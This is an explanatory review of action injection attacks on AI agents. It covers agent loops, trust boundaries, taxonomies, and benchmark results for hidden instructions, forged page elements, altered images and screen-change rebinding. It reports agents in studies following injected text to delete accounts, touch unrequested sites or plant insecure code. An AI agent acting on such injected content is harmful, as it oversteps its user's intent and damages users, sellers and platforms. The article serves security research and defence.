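# Action injection attacks on AI agents: how manipulated inputs lead to unintended actions

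## How an agent turns what it perceives into an action

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. Agents read email, shop on websites, edit code and control robots. In an action injection attack, someone who controls part of what an agent perceives (a web page, a screenshot, a tool's reply, a camera image) causes it to do something its user did not intend. An agent goes through several steps between receiving a web page and clicking on it, and researchers have attacked every step. The attacks are hard to follow without knowing how these steps normally work.

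The model takes in text and images and produces text, so it cannot click anything by itself. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research on agents, therefore divides an agent into four parts: the model; the harness, the software that assembles the model's input and acts on its output; the environment, such as a website or a desktop; and the user or institution that delegates the task. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for letting Claude models operate a desktop, describes the same division. Claude requests an action, and the developer's application performs it, captures the result and sends that back. OpenAI has a similar arrangement and calls the code that performs the action a driver.

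A wrong click can happen because the model chose the wrong button or because the harness clicked something other than the button the model chose.

### Summarising product reviews, step by step

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how a shopping agent responds to a user's request to summarise a product's reviews when nobody interferes.

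The agent first calls a page-reading tool, which fetches the page's code and removes formatting tags and invisible content. The tool then gives each remaining element, including buttons, links and visible text, an element identifier, a short label the agent can use to refer to it later. In the resulting compact listing, one line might describe a button named "Next Page" with the identifier ref_7. The tool also builds a map from each identifier to the real element in the browser. The harness stores this map and gives the model only the listing.

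The harness then adds the listing to the agent context, which is everything the model receives when it decides what to do: the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the record of past actions, and the resulting observations. An observation is whatever the agent gets from its surroundings at one step, in this case page text.

The model infers from the listing that the next page has more reviews, and it outputs a command to click ref_7. The harness looks up ref_7 in its map, finds the real "Next Page" button and clicks it. The website loads more reviews, the harness reads the page again, and the cycle repeats until the model has enough material and replies with a summary instead of a command.

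Other agents show the model a screenshot. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents that list the page's elements as text from agents that draw numbered boxes on a screenshot so that the model can answer with a number. Many of the text-listing agents also send a screenshot, because the list alone is often not enough to tell which of several similar products is the right one.

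Han and colleagues also describe a step that the shopping run covers only briefly. In many research agents, the model answers in ordinary prose, such as a recommendation to click element 21 and a note that this element matches the product. An action parser, the part of the harness that turns the model's text into an executable command, searches the answer for the command and discards the explanation. The browser receives only the click and the number 21, so the explanation has no effect on what it does next.

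Commercial interfaces simplify this step by having the model produce a tool call, a structured output that names an operation and its arguments. The harness then only has to read the fields. Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, the companion documentation for web pages, describes how the model can put several calls into one reply, such as clicking the search box, typing a word and pressing Enter. The harness runs them in order and stops at the first failure. Grouping calls saves time, but the model chooses the later actions before seeing the results of the earlier ones.

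### The loop as a formula

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IterInject*, write the whole cycle in two lines:

cₜ = (τ, a₁ … aₜ₋₁, o₁ … oₜ₋₁)

aₜ = A(cₜ)

Here τ is the user's instruction, the a's are past actions and the o's are the observations that followed them. Together they form the context cₜ at step t. The agent A maps this context to the next action aₜ. The harness carries out aₜ, receives a new observation oₜ, and adds both to the context for step t + 1. Zhu and Cai trace the pattern to ReAct, an early method that had a language model alternate between reasoning, acting and reading the result.

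Observations accumulate in this notation, so a page the agent read at the second step can still influence the ninth if the harness has kept it. *Efficient GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate graphical interfaces, therefore has a separate symbol for the context the agent has retained. The formula gives the user's instruction, τ, its own place, but the model receives τ in one long input alongside text written by strangers.

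The second line compresses a great deal. Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026), in *Secure-CUA*, split it in two:

aₜ = Generate(U, Hₜ, oₜ)

ℓₜ = Ground(aₜ, oₜ)

U is the user's instruction, Hₜ the history and oₜ the current screen. Generate produces an intended action in something close to plain language, and Ground converts it into commands ℓₜ that a computer can execute. In their example, a shopkeeper wants a customer's review copied into the Description field of a product page. Generate should return "type this text into the Description field". Ground should then return a click at a point (x, y) inside that field, followed by the keystrokes. An agent can get the first step right and the second wrong, for instance by correctly choosing Description but typing into Title. One model may do both steps in a single pass, so the split is a way of thinking about agents more than a description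 of their code. It shows that the agent uses the screen, oₜ, twice, once to decide what to do and once to decide where to do it.

### Where the chain can break

An agent turns what it perceives into an action in seven stages. Capture is the moment when the harness reads the agent's surroundings, and representation is the form it converts that reading into. Interpretation is the model's understanding of the content, such as which line is a button and who wrote which comment. Selection is the choice of an action. Parsing extracts a command from the model's output, target resolution finds the actual item the command refers to, and execution performs the operation.

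All seven can go wrong without an attacker. Representation is a common source of errors. Page-reading tools often rely on the accessibility tree, a structured description of a page or program that exists mainly for screen readers. *Tactile* (2026), which proposes building agents around these trees, reports that real applications often expose trees that are incomplete, out of date or misleading. A drawing canvas or an embedded video may have no useful entry at all. Anthropic tells developers to cut off a page reading at 50,000 characters, so the model may see only the top of a long page. Small print in screenshots also becomes illegible when the harness shrinks the image, which is why Claude has a separate zoom action.

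Target resolution depends heavily on how the agent names its targets. An element identifier works only while the mapping from identifiers to elements is current. According to *Snapshots*, documentation for the browser-automation tool Playwright, an identifier is valid only until the page changes; using it after that produces an error and a suggestion to read the page again. Anthropic leaves this check to developers because its servers cannot detect whether an identifier is out of date. It also tells developers not to renumber elements while the model is still using the old numbers. Han and colleagues point out that even an ordinary reload can reorder the products on a page, so that the same number refers to a different product.

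An agent that clicks by pixel coordinates has no map that can go stale, but it also gets no error message when a click misses its target, because the click lands on whatever is at that point. If the harness scales the screenshot down before sending it, it must also scale the model's coordinates back up, or every click will be shifted. The page can also change during the observation-to-action gap, which is the time between capturing the screen and executing the action decided from it. The driver in OpenAI's sample code checks that a proposed click falls inside the one permitted control, then checks again just before clicking in case the page has changed.

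The links look different from one kind of agent to another:

| Link | Page-text agent | Screenshot agent | Tool-calling agent | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | Reads the page's code or accessibility tree | Takes an image of the screen | Receives a service's reply | Takes camera frames and other sensor readings |
| Representation | Text listing with identifiers | Image, sometimes with numbered boxes | Structured text with named fields | Image data, sometimes a separate map of objects |
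| Interpretation and selection | Model reads the listing and picks an element | Model looks at the image and picks a spot or a number | Model reads the fields and picks an operation | Model connects the scene to the task and picks a movement or plan |
| Parsing | Command and identifier | Command and coordinates or number | Operation name and arguments | Plan steps, program code or encoded movements |
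| Target resolution | Identifier to page element | Coordinates to whatever lies beneath | Argument to a file, account or address | Position to a physical object |
| Execution | Browser event | Mouse and keyboard input | Request to the service | Motor movement |

Few products use only one method to read the screen and act on it. *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026) reports that most computer-use agents still look at screenshots and control the mouse and keyboard, though designs that add programmatic access are becoming more common. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) finds that many deployed systems mix page structure, screenshots and specialised recognition models within a single task. For browsers, Anthropic advises using identifiers where the page has a usable accessibility tree and falling back on coordinates elsewhere. An agent that does both has the weaknesses of both methods, and which ones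 apply can change from one click to the next.

Robots differ most from the shopping agent. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the robot's loop as a longer chain, in which the task, memory and sensor readings lead to a picture of the world, then to reasoning, a plan, an action, a new state of the robot, and finally a new state of its physical surroundings. In some robots, each of these is a separate object that software could inspect. A vision-language-action model, which maps camera images and a spoken or written task directly to movements, may not expose a world picture, reasoning or a plan. A robot also gets no error message and cannot reload to start again. A slightly wrong movement changes what the camera sees next, and the following movement starts from there, so small errors can grow over a long task.

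### Instructions, data and trust

Choi and colleagues divide the agent context into instructions and agent data, which they compare to a program's code and the data it works on. Instructions are the text meant to guide the model, chiefly the developer's standing prompt and the user's request. Agent data is everything the agent retrieves or generates as it works. Conventional software can keep code and data separate, so that a customer's name in a database does not run as a command. A language model has no such barrier. It reads instructions and data as one sequence and infers, usually correctly, which is which.

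Stopping data from influencing the agent would not help either, because the reviews are supposed to determine what the summary contains, and the "Next Page" label is supposed to prompt a click. The difficulty is letting data inform an action without letting it control which action the agent chooses.

Agent data divides further by who controls it. When an agent fetches an email, the mail service fills in the message ID and the sender field, while whoever wrote the message fills in the subject and the body. Choi and colleagues call the first kind trusted data and the second untrusted data. "Trusted" describes where a value came from, so a genuine sender field shows which account sent the message, but the account's owner may still be malicious. Both kinds reach the model in one block of text, where quotation marks, colons and braces separate the fields. In the shopping run, ref_7 is trusted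 because the page-reading tool assigned it, while the text of a review is untrusted.

Where to draw the line between trusted and untrusted content is partly a matter of judgment. Choudhary and colleagues count a shop's own buttons and field labels as trusted and its customer reviews and advertisements as untrusted. This assumes that the site's developer is honest and that the harness can tell these elements apart. Anthropic tells developers to treat everything a page supplies as untrusted. This stricter rule suits an agent that browses the open web, where a site's owner may be the attacker, but it discards a useful distinction when the agent works on one known shop.

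### What the attacker knows, and how studies count success

Studies differ in how much they let the attacker know. In a white-box setting, the attacker knows the agent's code and the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). Han and colleagues give the attacker this access during preparation, but let the attacker alter only one image once the agent is running. In a black-box setting, the attacker knows neither. The attacker in Chen and colleagues' study cannot see the model's internals, the developer's prompt or the user's instruction, and can only watch what the agent visibly does. Liu and colleagues use "gray-box" for cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the system's design but not all of its parameters. White-box access is realistic for models whose weights anyone can download. For other models, it is mainly useful for estimating the worst case. What an attacker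 knows is separate from what they control, since someone with no inside knowledge can still post a product review for the agent to read.

Many studies borrow their scoring measures from *AgentDojo* (2024), a test environment that pairs ordinary user tasks with attacker goals. Benign utility is the share of user tasks an agent completes when not under attack. Targeted attack success rate is the share of task-and-goal pairs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Utility under attack counts the pairs in which the agent finishes the user's task without any harmful side effect. For utility under attack, Chen and colleagues instead count a user's task as completed even if the agent also did what the attacker wanted, and they report separately how often both happened.

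An attack success rate means little without the study's definition of success. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) contrasts a model that produces unsafe text with an agent that sends an unauthorised email. Some studies would count the first as a success, others only the second. Han and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the browser performs the intended click on the intended element, which is about as strict as a criterion for web agents gets.

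Benign utility helps interpret the attack success rate because, as *ActGov* (2026) observes, a defence that blocks every action brings that rate close to zero but leaves the agent useless. Even undefended agents fail many ordinary tasks. Zhu and Cai report that in the original study of WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites, the best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41% of tasks, compared with 78.24% for people. Choudhary and colleagues' undefended agent, running on three models from 2026, averaged 55.12% on a selection of 400 WebArena tasks. Some attacks will therefore fail simply because the agent got lost before reaching the attacker's content, so a low attack success rate can reflect an agent's incompetence rather than its resistance to attack.

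## What action injection is and how it differs from prompt injection

"Action injection" is not a settled term. Researchers, government agencies and security companies use several names for attacks that make an agent do something its user did not intend, and the meanings of these names overlap but are not identical.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) use the phrase "action injection attacks" in passing in *Towards Hijacking the Actions of Large Language Model-based Applications*, but usually call them "action hijacking". Their attacker is a malicious user who uses records already in an application's database to make it generate harmful plans. In most work on web agents, the user is the victim instead. The paper covers the plans the model generates, but not whether any tool carries them out.

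The US government uses the term "agent hijacking" for attacks that insert malicious instructions into data an agent may read, so that the agent takes unintended, harmful actions. This definition comes from *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), published by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST also used the term in its request for public information on agent security in the Federal Register (2026).

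The term "environmental injection" comes from EIA, an attack on web agents that Liao and colleagues published in 2024. According to *SEAL* (2026), a paper on poisoned tools, EIA put instructions in inconspicuous parts of a web page's code and got agents to reveal private data. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, lists EIA among the attacks that reach an agent through its environment and affect its actions.

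Two newer terms are narrower. Choi and colleagues use "agent data injection" for attacks in which the model mistakes untrusted data for trusted data, such as a sender's name. *Mind the Gap* (Qian, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses "action rebinding" for attacks in which a correctly chosen action affects a different target because the screen changed after the agent observed it.

Some of these names describe where an attack enters, others describe what the model gets wrong, and others describe the result, so one attack can have several names.

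### A result and a route

Action injection is easiest to define by its result, an unintended action that the agent carries out. Prompt injection is a method in which someone places text in a model's input and the model wrongly obeys or trusts it. An attack is both when an email tells an agent to forward confidential messages and the agent does so.

Prompt injection often happens without action injection. *AI Agent Traps* (Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, cites an experiment by Verma and Yadav on 280 static web pages. Instructions hidden in the pages' code altered the models' summaries in 15% to 29% of cases, depending on the model. The altered summaries may have misled a reader, but no agent bought, sent or deleted anything. Action injection without prompt injection is less familiar. Action rebinding is the clearest example because the attacker's text need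 not deceive the model.

The word "unintended" makes the definition depend on what the user asked for. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document that contains a request to send a finished report to a certain address. The request is part of the text to summarise if the user asked for a summary, but a legitimate instruction if the user asked the agent to do what the document says. The document alone therefore doesn't determine whether sending the report would be an attack.

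Action injection also requires an attacker. Qian and colleagues describe a phone agent that is about to send a message when a call comes in, and its tap answers the call instead. This is the same failure as action rebinding, but it happens by accident.

Persuasion is harder to classify. Franklin and colleagues cite a study by Ben-Zion and colleagues in which shopping agents on a budget reliably chose less nutritious groceries after reading distressing stories. The stories contained no instructions or forged data. If a seller used this effect deliberately, the purchases would arguably count as action injection, but then it is hard to say why purchases prompted by a flattering product description would not. A workable test is whether the user, knowing how the agent made its choice, would say it had failed to do what they asked, though many cases would still be disputed.

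Even when a person approves an agent's action, they may not have intended it. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps* lists misleading summaries and approval fatigue among the ways an attacker can target the person behind an agent. Someone who clicks "approve" on a false description of a payment has technically authorised the payment without intending it.

### Two formulas for two mistakes

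Choi and colleagues write a single call to the model as LLM(I, D). I is the instruction. D is the agent data, made up of trusted data Dₜ and untrusted data Dᵤ. The output consists of tool calls and, eventually, a final answer. Dₐ is what the attacker wrote, and the sign ‖ means that one piece of text is embedded in another. For instruction injection they write:

LLM(I, (Dₜ, Dᵤ ‖ Dₐ)) ≈ᴵᴵ LLM(I ‖ Dₐ, (Dₜ, Dᵤ))

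The left side represents the real situation, where the attacker's text is inside untrusted data such as the body of an email. The right side represents a hypothetical situation where the same text is part of the instructions. The sign ≈ᴵᴵ means that, under instruction injection, the two calls produce almost the same output, so the model acts as though its user or developer had written the attacker's text.

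For agent data injection the formula is:

LLM(I, (Dₜ, Dᵤ ‖ Dₐ)) ≈ᴬᴰᴵ LLM(I, (Dₜ ‖ Dₐ, Dᵤ))

The left side is identical because the attacker has put text in the same place. On the right, Dₐ is now part of the trusted data instead of the instructions. In Choi and colleagues' email example, the model mistakes part of one email's body for a second email from someone else. The mail service recorded the true sender correctly, but the model misread where the first email ended.

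Both formulas compare only outputs, not the model's internal processes. A researcher could in principle test them by placing the same text in each position and observing what the agent does. Neither formula specifies how similar outputs must be to count as "almost the same".

Instruction injection makes an agent mistake text for a command, while agent data injection makes it mistake text for a fact. Choi and colleagues conclude that instruction injection replaces the user's task with the attacker's, while agent data injection leaves the agent working on the user's task with the attacker's data. But an injected instruction can also add a task and let the agent finish the user's, which is why Chen and colleagues counted how often agents did both. A defence that only keeps commands out of the data does not protect an agent from false facts.

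### When the decision is right and the target is wrong

Neither formula covers action rebinding, because neither includes time. Qian and colleagues describe a phone agent's cycle like this:

Oᵢ = Obs(S(Tₒ))

Aᵢ = Plan(Oᵢ, M)

In each cycle, the agent captures the screen, plans an action from that capture and its memory, and then performs the action. This assumes that the screen stays the same between the capture and the action, an assumption Qian and colleagues call visual atomicity. A malicious app on the phone can make it false by bringing a different app to the front before the agent acts.

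In their illustration, the user asks the agent to write a note. The agent sees the notes app and correctly decides to tap the button for a new note. By the time the tap arrives, a shopping app is on the screen, and the tap lands on its purchase button. The agent's observation was accurate when it was made and the plan followed from it, so someone reading the agent's reasoning afterwards would find nothing wrong.

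Qian and colleagues contrast this with indirect prompt injection and with clickjacking, in which a disguised page element tricks a person into clicking. Both of those corrupt the decision, whereas rebinding leaves the decision intact and changes what the action hits. The difference is clearest for a single tap. To get past confirmation dialogs, Qian and colleagues also had to influence the agent's judgment by making the dialog seem consistent with its task. Longer attacks can therefore combine rebinding with manipulation of the agent's decisions.

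### The same purchase by four routes

Suppose a user asks a shopping agent to buy a particular $30 kettle, and the agent orders a $200 kettle from another seller. The order confirmation looks the same whatever caused the agent to order the wrong kettle.

The page can contain a hidden instruction to order the $200 kettle, which the model obeys as if it came from the user. Part of a customer review can be forged to look like the $30 kettle's "Buy" button, so the model clicks it and the click goes to the $200 kettle. An altered product photograph can lead the model to conclude that the $200 kettle is the one the user described. Han and colleagues studied attacks that use manipulated images in this way. The screen can also change after the model picks the right button, so that the $200 kettle's button is in its place when the click arrives.

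The last column of the table compares the agent's choice with what a careful person would have chosen from exactly the same input.

| Route | Did the agent follow an injected instruction? | Did it keep to the user's task? | Did its decision fit the observation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | Yes | No, or only alongside the attacker's task | No |
| Forged page element | No | Yes | Only as the model misread it |
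| Manipulated image | No | Yes | No, though the model may say it did |
| Changed screen | No | Yes | Yes |

Each row of the table describes a pure case. Franklin and colleagues cite work by Bagdasaryan and colleagues in which changes to an image that people would struggle to notice carried instructions that the model then followed. Such an image would belong in the first row, even though the attacker supplied no readable text.

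Only the first row contains a command that a filter could detect. A check on whether the agent is still doing what the user asked may also miss the other three cases, since in each of them the agent is trying to buy the $30 kettle. To work out what went wrong, an investigator would need to know what the agent received, what the model chose and which element the click reached.

### The case for one broad label

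Choi and colleagues class agent data injection as a kind of indirect prompt injection, alongside instruction injection, so under their definition the forged page element and the hidden instruction are both prompt injection. The grouping makes sense because the attacker has the same powers in both cases. They can post a review or send an email, but they cannot tamper with the agent, the developer's prompt or the user's request. Both attacks also work because the agent's context mixes different kinds of content with no enforced boundary between them. Instruction injection exploits the missing boundary between instructions and data, while agent data injection exploits the one between trusted and untrusted data.

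A broad label is often enough. To decide whether an agent with access to its payment system should read email from strangers, a company does not need to know which mistake the model would make. A single heading also makes incident reports easier to collect, especially early on, when nobody yet knows how the agent went wrong.

CAISI's wording has moved in this direction. In January 2025, CAISI called agent hijacking "a type of indirect prompt injection". About a year later, its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* said agent hijacking was "also known as indirect prompt injection". Both posts still define the attack by malicious instructions, so a forged button or a changed screen fits neither definition well.

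The broad label "prompt injection" works much less well for claims about defences. Chang and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, argue that a low attack success rate on one benchmark (a standard set of test cases for comparing systems) may reflect a narrow selection of attacks. Even combined, the nine benchmarks they examined had no test case for 13% of the possible pairings of attack properties. They also describe a defence that limits what untrusted sources can make an agent do. It can work as designed and still miss a malicious rule that the agent saves to memory and later reads back as trusted guidance. Calling such a defence "resistant to prompt injection" would hide that gap.

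Chang and colleagues define prompt injection as the injection of instructions, while Choi and colleagues do not require an instruction. The two papers, published within months of each other, therefore disagree about whether a forged sender's name is prompt injection. A developer who reads "protected against prompt injection" in a product description cannot tell which definition the vendor is using.

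The boundary between prompt injection and jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break its own safety rules, is also disputed. Willison, a software developer, argued in his January 2024 post *Adversarial Machine Learning* that NIST had wrongly classified jailbreaking as a form of direct prompt injection.

Even the broadest of these definitions excludes the changed-screen attack, in which the model doesn't follow or rely on anything it shouldn't. This gap is the best argument for a separate term defined by the result.

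### Two taxonomies compared

Franklin and colleagues sort attacks into six classes by what they target: content injection (the agent's perception), semantic manipulation (its reasoning), cognitive state traps (its memory and learning), behavioural control (its actions), systemic traps (groups of agents) and human-in-the-loop traps (the human overseer). They acknowledge that the classes overlap and that the last two are more theoretical than the rest.

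The kettle example shows how much content injection and behavioural control overlap. A command hidden in a page's code is content injection because people cannot see it, and also behavioural control because it is a command. The altered photograph fits under content injection, and the forged button fits there loosely. The changed screen has no natural place in the scheme, because the scheme covers content made to misdirect an agent, and in Qian and colleagues' example the agent read the notes app correctly.

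Franklin and colleagues define the behavioural control class narrowly, as explicit commands that exploit an agent's readiness to follow instructions. An attack that causes an unintended purchase without such a command would be classed under perception or reasoning, even though the harm is in the action.

Chang and colleagues cover fewer attacks in more detail. They classify an injected instruction together with the user's task and the system the instruction enters, using nine dimensions with two categories each. They include a dimension only if it captures something the others miss and changes which defences apply. The last column of the table shows their classification of the hidden command to buy the $200 kettle.

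| Dimension | Categories | The hidden kettle command |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Trusted or untrusted under the system's policy | Untrusted, if the policy treats sellers' text that way |
| Fragmentation | One payload or several | One |
| Visibility to the user | Visible or hidden | Hidden |
| Interpretability once exposed | Direct, or only after decoding | Direct |
| Conditionality | Unconditional or conditional | Unconditional |
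| Change to the agent itself | None intended, or intended | None intended |
| Relation to the user's topic | On-topic or off-topic | On-topic |
| Intended effect | Changes which tools the agent uses, or only the content | Only the content |
| User's original task | Preserved or disrupted | Disrupted |

The agent was going to buy a kettle anyway, so the attack changes only which one it buys. A "content-only" injection can thus affect how an agent spends someone's money, and a defence that monitors only which tools the agent uses would detect nothing unusual.

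The effect labels record what the attacker was trying to achieve, whether or not the agent does it. A benchmark could therefore contain thousands of prompt injections and produce no action injections when researchers run it on a robust agent.

Sorting attacks by where they enter can also give a misleading impression of what researchers study. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviews 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 and assigns their subjects to four layers: perception, brain, action and interaction. Perception accounted for 66% of the papers and action for 4.7% (four papers). Hossain and colleagues conclude that research does not match real-world risk. But they classify prompt injection under perception and reserve the action layer for problems such as tool misuse and code injection. An email that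 tricks an agent into sending money could therefore count as perception, so the 4.7% is a poor measure of how much work exists on unintended actions.

### Official vocabularies

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of software security risks, has separate entries for prompt injection (LLM01) and "Agent Goal Hijack" (ASI01). Adversa AI, a security company, describes goal hijack as manipulating an agent's stated or inferred objectives so that its actions diverge from what the user wanted. The causes it lists include malicious instructions, compromised tool outputs and tampering with the agent's environment. Goal hijack is close to action injection, but in three of the four kettle cases the agent's goal never changes.

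NIST describes the problem by its result. Finadium's *NIST finalizes guidelines for adversarial attacks on AI systems* quotes the 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which warns that hostile inputs could hijack an agent into "performing adversary-specified actions". This wording covers both forged data and hidden instructions.

A new draft of the taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), came out on 9 November 2026. According to NIST (2026), it focuses on attacks on agentic systems and includes a new index for them. The draft uses "SI", for super intelligence, where NIST (2025) used "AI". The public can comment on it until 18 December 2026.

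## Hidden instructions that lead to tool calls

The best-known way to cause an unintended action is instruction injection, in which the model follows instructions contained in a web page, email, document or tool reply. Researchers usually credit the idea to Greshake and colleagues, whose 2023 paper *Not What You've Signed Up For* described attacks on applications built around language models.

InjecAgent, a 2024 benchmark, measured the attack on agents that call tools. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) cite its finding that GPT-4 was vulnerable 24% to 47% of the time. They also ran 50 of InjecAgent's cases on twelve newer models, using the stronger of the benchmark's two attack settings. The attacks never worked on ten of the models, but they worked 2% of the time on Grok 4.20 and 42% on Llama 4 Maverick.

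Those results may understate the threat, because the benchmark's wording is public and never changes. Other work from 2026 finds that success depends heavily on where the injected text is, what action it is meant to trigger and whether the attacker can revise it.

### From a line of text to an executed action

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair a program. In the project's README, the file of introductory notes that comes with most software, someone has added an instruction to list every file in the system. Several things have to happen before the agent carries out that instruction.

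A hidden instruction can trigger a tool call only if the agent reads the text that contains it. *ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats a spot as a viable injection point only if it holds free text, the attacker can write to it and the agent reads it during its task. The study used language models to build 191 simulated environments for tool-calling agents, and only 88 remained after filtering for such spots. Models also differ in which files they open. *Where You Inject Matters* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro opened a project's README and TODO files in under 5% of runs, but opened the project's code and data files in 77% to 88%.

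The hidden instructions then have to reach the agent's context. *MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) found that new posts on a busy forum sank down the feed before the agent saw them, while replies to existing posts reached it.

Once a hidden instruction is in the context, the model may follow it instead of the user's request. When an attack fails, the model has usually ignored the instruction rather than explicitly refused it, so the user often gets no warning of the attempt. In Guo and colleagues' tool-use tests, GPT-4o ignored 81.3% of the unsuccessful injected texts it read and explicitly refused 0.7%. GPT-5.4 refused 33.2% and ignored the rest.

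Chen and colleagues studied this competition inside one model, Qwen3.5-27B. Attention is the weighting that determines how much each part of the input affects the model's processing of the rest. In the model's middle and late layers, successful injections received much more attention than failed ones. Experiments that altered the model's internal activity supported a causal link.

If the model acts on the line, it may call a tool the user's task never required, or it may make the planned call and change only an argument, as in the kettle example. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, tested how much the attacker's goal affects the success rate with two shopping agents. When the attacker wanted the agent to buy a different product in the category the user had asked for, the attack succeeded in 71% and 79% of runs. The success rate fell to 31% and 28% for a product in another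 category, and was 6% and 28% when the attacker wanted something other than a purchase.

Finally, the call has to pass whatever checks the system has, and some checks have too little information to catch an attack. Syros and colleagues tested Agent-E, which has one component that plans and another that operates the browser. The planner receives only a report of whether each step succeeded, so it cannot detect when the browser component has started following an attacker's instructions.

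### The same text in different places

Guo and colleagues kept the attacker's text the same and changed only where it appeared. They built 30 long tasks in coding, tool use (including email, banking and travel) and office workflow. Agents doing these tasks went through 36 locations, such as source files, restaurant reviews, calendar entries and Slack messages. The researchers paired them with 24 attacker goals and put the text at the start, middle or end of each location.

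A script checked whether the attacker's goal had been achieved. The success rates cover only runs in which the agent had read the text, so a location does not look safe merely because the agent never went there. These are the percentages for GPT-5.4 on the coding tasks:

| Attacker's goal | README | TODO file | Code file | Data file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List all files for later collection | 86 | 61 | 19 | 30 |
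| Add a database function with a known security hole | 79 | 59 | 11 | 28 |
| Copy the system's account file | 17 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Write a discriminatory selection function | 0 | 4 | 10 | 5 |
| Plant a destructive command shortcut | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Delete the account file | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fetch a risky web page and follow its instructions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On average, text in the two documentation files worked 2.6 times as often as text in code or data files. Guo and colleagues call this the trust region effect, though they measured only the model's behaviour, not anything like trust inside it. Nearly all of the difference comes from the first two goals, which look like ordinary programming work. For the discriminatory function, text in code or data files worked more often. The text's location seems to matter most for requests that the model might have followed anyway.

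GPT-5.4 did treat outside text with some caution. The same text at the end of the user's own prompt succeeded every time for the first four goals in the table. (Tool descriptions, which a later section covers, were about as effective as the prompt.)

The most dangerous locations for hidden instructions depend on the model. GPT-4o was most vulnerable to instructions in web pages and reviews, where attacks succeeded in 55% to 64% of cases depending on the group of goals, compared with 19% to 36% for email. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more vulnerable to shared documents and calendar entries. When GPT-5.4 chose the best place for an attack, it did not reliably beat a fixed ranking based on past success rates.

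Within a location, hidden instructions worked best at the end, but the size of the advantage varied. For GPT-4o on tool-use tasks, success rose from 39.5% at the start to 51.2% at the end. For GPT-5.4 on coding tasks, it rose only from 12.6% to 13.0%. Mou and colleagues also found that instructions worked better in later fields of a tool's reply than in earlier ones, and that free-text replies were more vulnerable than structured ones.

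The two studies reached different results on timing. Mou and colleagues report that attacks work better when the agent meets them early in a task. Guo and colleagues tested all 24 possible reading orders for one workflow task in 1,440 runs and found little effect. Their design isolates timing better, because an earlier injection point in Mou and colleagues' setup could also mean a different kind of text field. But attacks rarely worked on the single task Guo and colleagues tested, so they could have missed a modest effect.

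The choice of model mattered more than any of these factors. Across all coding locations, the fixed text succeeded in 67.0% of cases on Gemini 3.1 Pro, 12.2% on GPT-5.4, 0.6% on GPT-5.6 and none on Claude Opus 5.

### Attacks that take several steps

Many harmful actions on the web take several steps. To delete someone's account, an agent may have to leave the page it is on, log in, find the settings and confirm. Syros and colleagues therefore counted separately how often an agent took up the attacker's goal and how often it achieved that goal.

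One study tested GPT-4o running in BrowserUse, a widely used web agent, on working copies of a code-hosting site, a forum, a classifieds site and a database tool. The attacker could post only what an ordinary user could post. The study ran each of eleven combinations of user task and attacker goal five times. The agent started pursuing the attacker's goal in 43 of the 55 runs and completed it in 18. It never managed to install an eavesdropping connection on a code repository, which required filling in a long form.

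GPT-4o often dropped the attacker's goal partway through and went back to the user's task, especially when the next action was irreversible. GPT-4.1 did this less often. It deleted the user's forum account in four of five runs, compared with one of five for GPT-4o.

Some attacks crossed from one site to another. In two of five runs, an agent browsing classified ads deleted a table of orders from a separate business database. In another test, an agent managing code issues logged in to a forum with the user's stored credentials and deleted the account there, though the user had not asked it to visit the forum.

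*MUZZLE* reports 44 attacks, but this counts successful runs across all the models and agents tested, not different techniques. The models were also fairly old, and the agents had no dedicated defences.

*ANGLER* (Huang, Lu et al., 2026) tested newer models on nine simulated websites and counted an attack as successful only if the unauthorised change was still in place when the agent stopped. Here too, many attacks failed partway. Agents clicked on malicious pop-ups in 52.4% of runs, but the attacker achieved their goal in only 17.1%.

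Huang and colleagues' attacks succeeded 20.36% of the time, averaged over eight models. That average includes attacks in which the attacker adds text to the user's instruction, which few real attackers can do. Instructions placed in ordinary page content succeeded 38.9% of the time on GPT-4o, 2.2% on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.0% on GPT-6.1 Sol. When the text was in the user's instruction, the success rate exceeded 30% on both of the newer models. These models were much better than GPT-4o at resisting commands from web pages, but not at resisting commands that seem to come from the user.

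An attack can do damage without reaching its goal. The agents completed 61.9% of ordinary tasks when left alone and 44.4% under attack.

### Who is harmed

An agent that buys the wrong product harms its user and may also take a sale from an honest seller and undermine the shop's rankings. Wang and colleagues built StakeBench to separate these harms. It has 264 attack cases in a simulated online shop, covering 12 kinds of harm to users, sellers and the platform. In the indirect attacks, the attacker could change only reviews, ratings and the information sellers provide.

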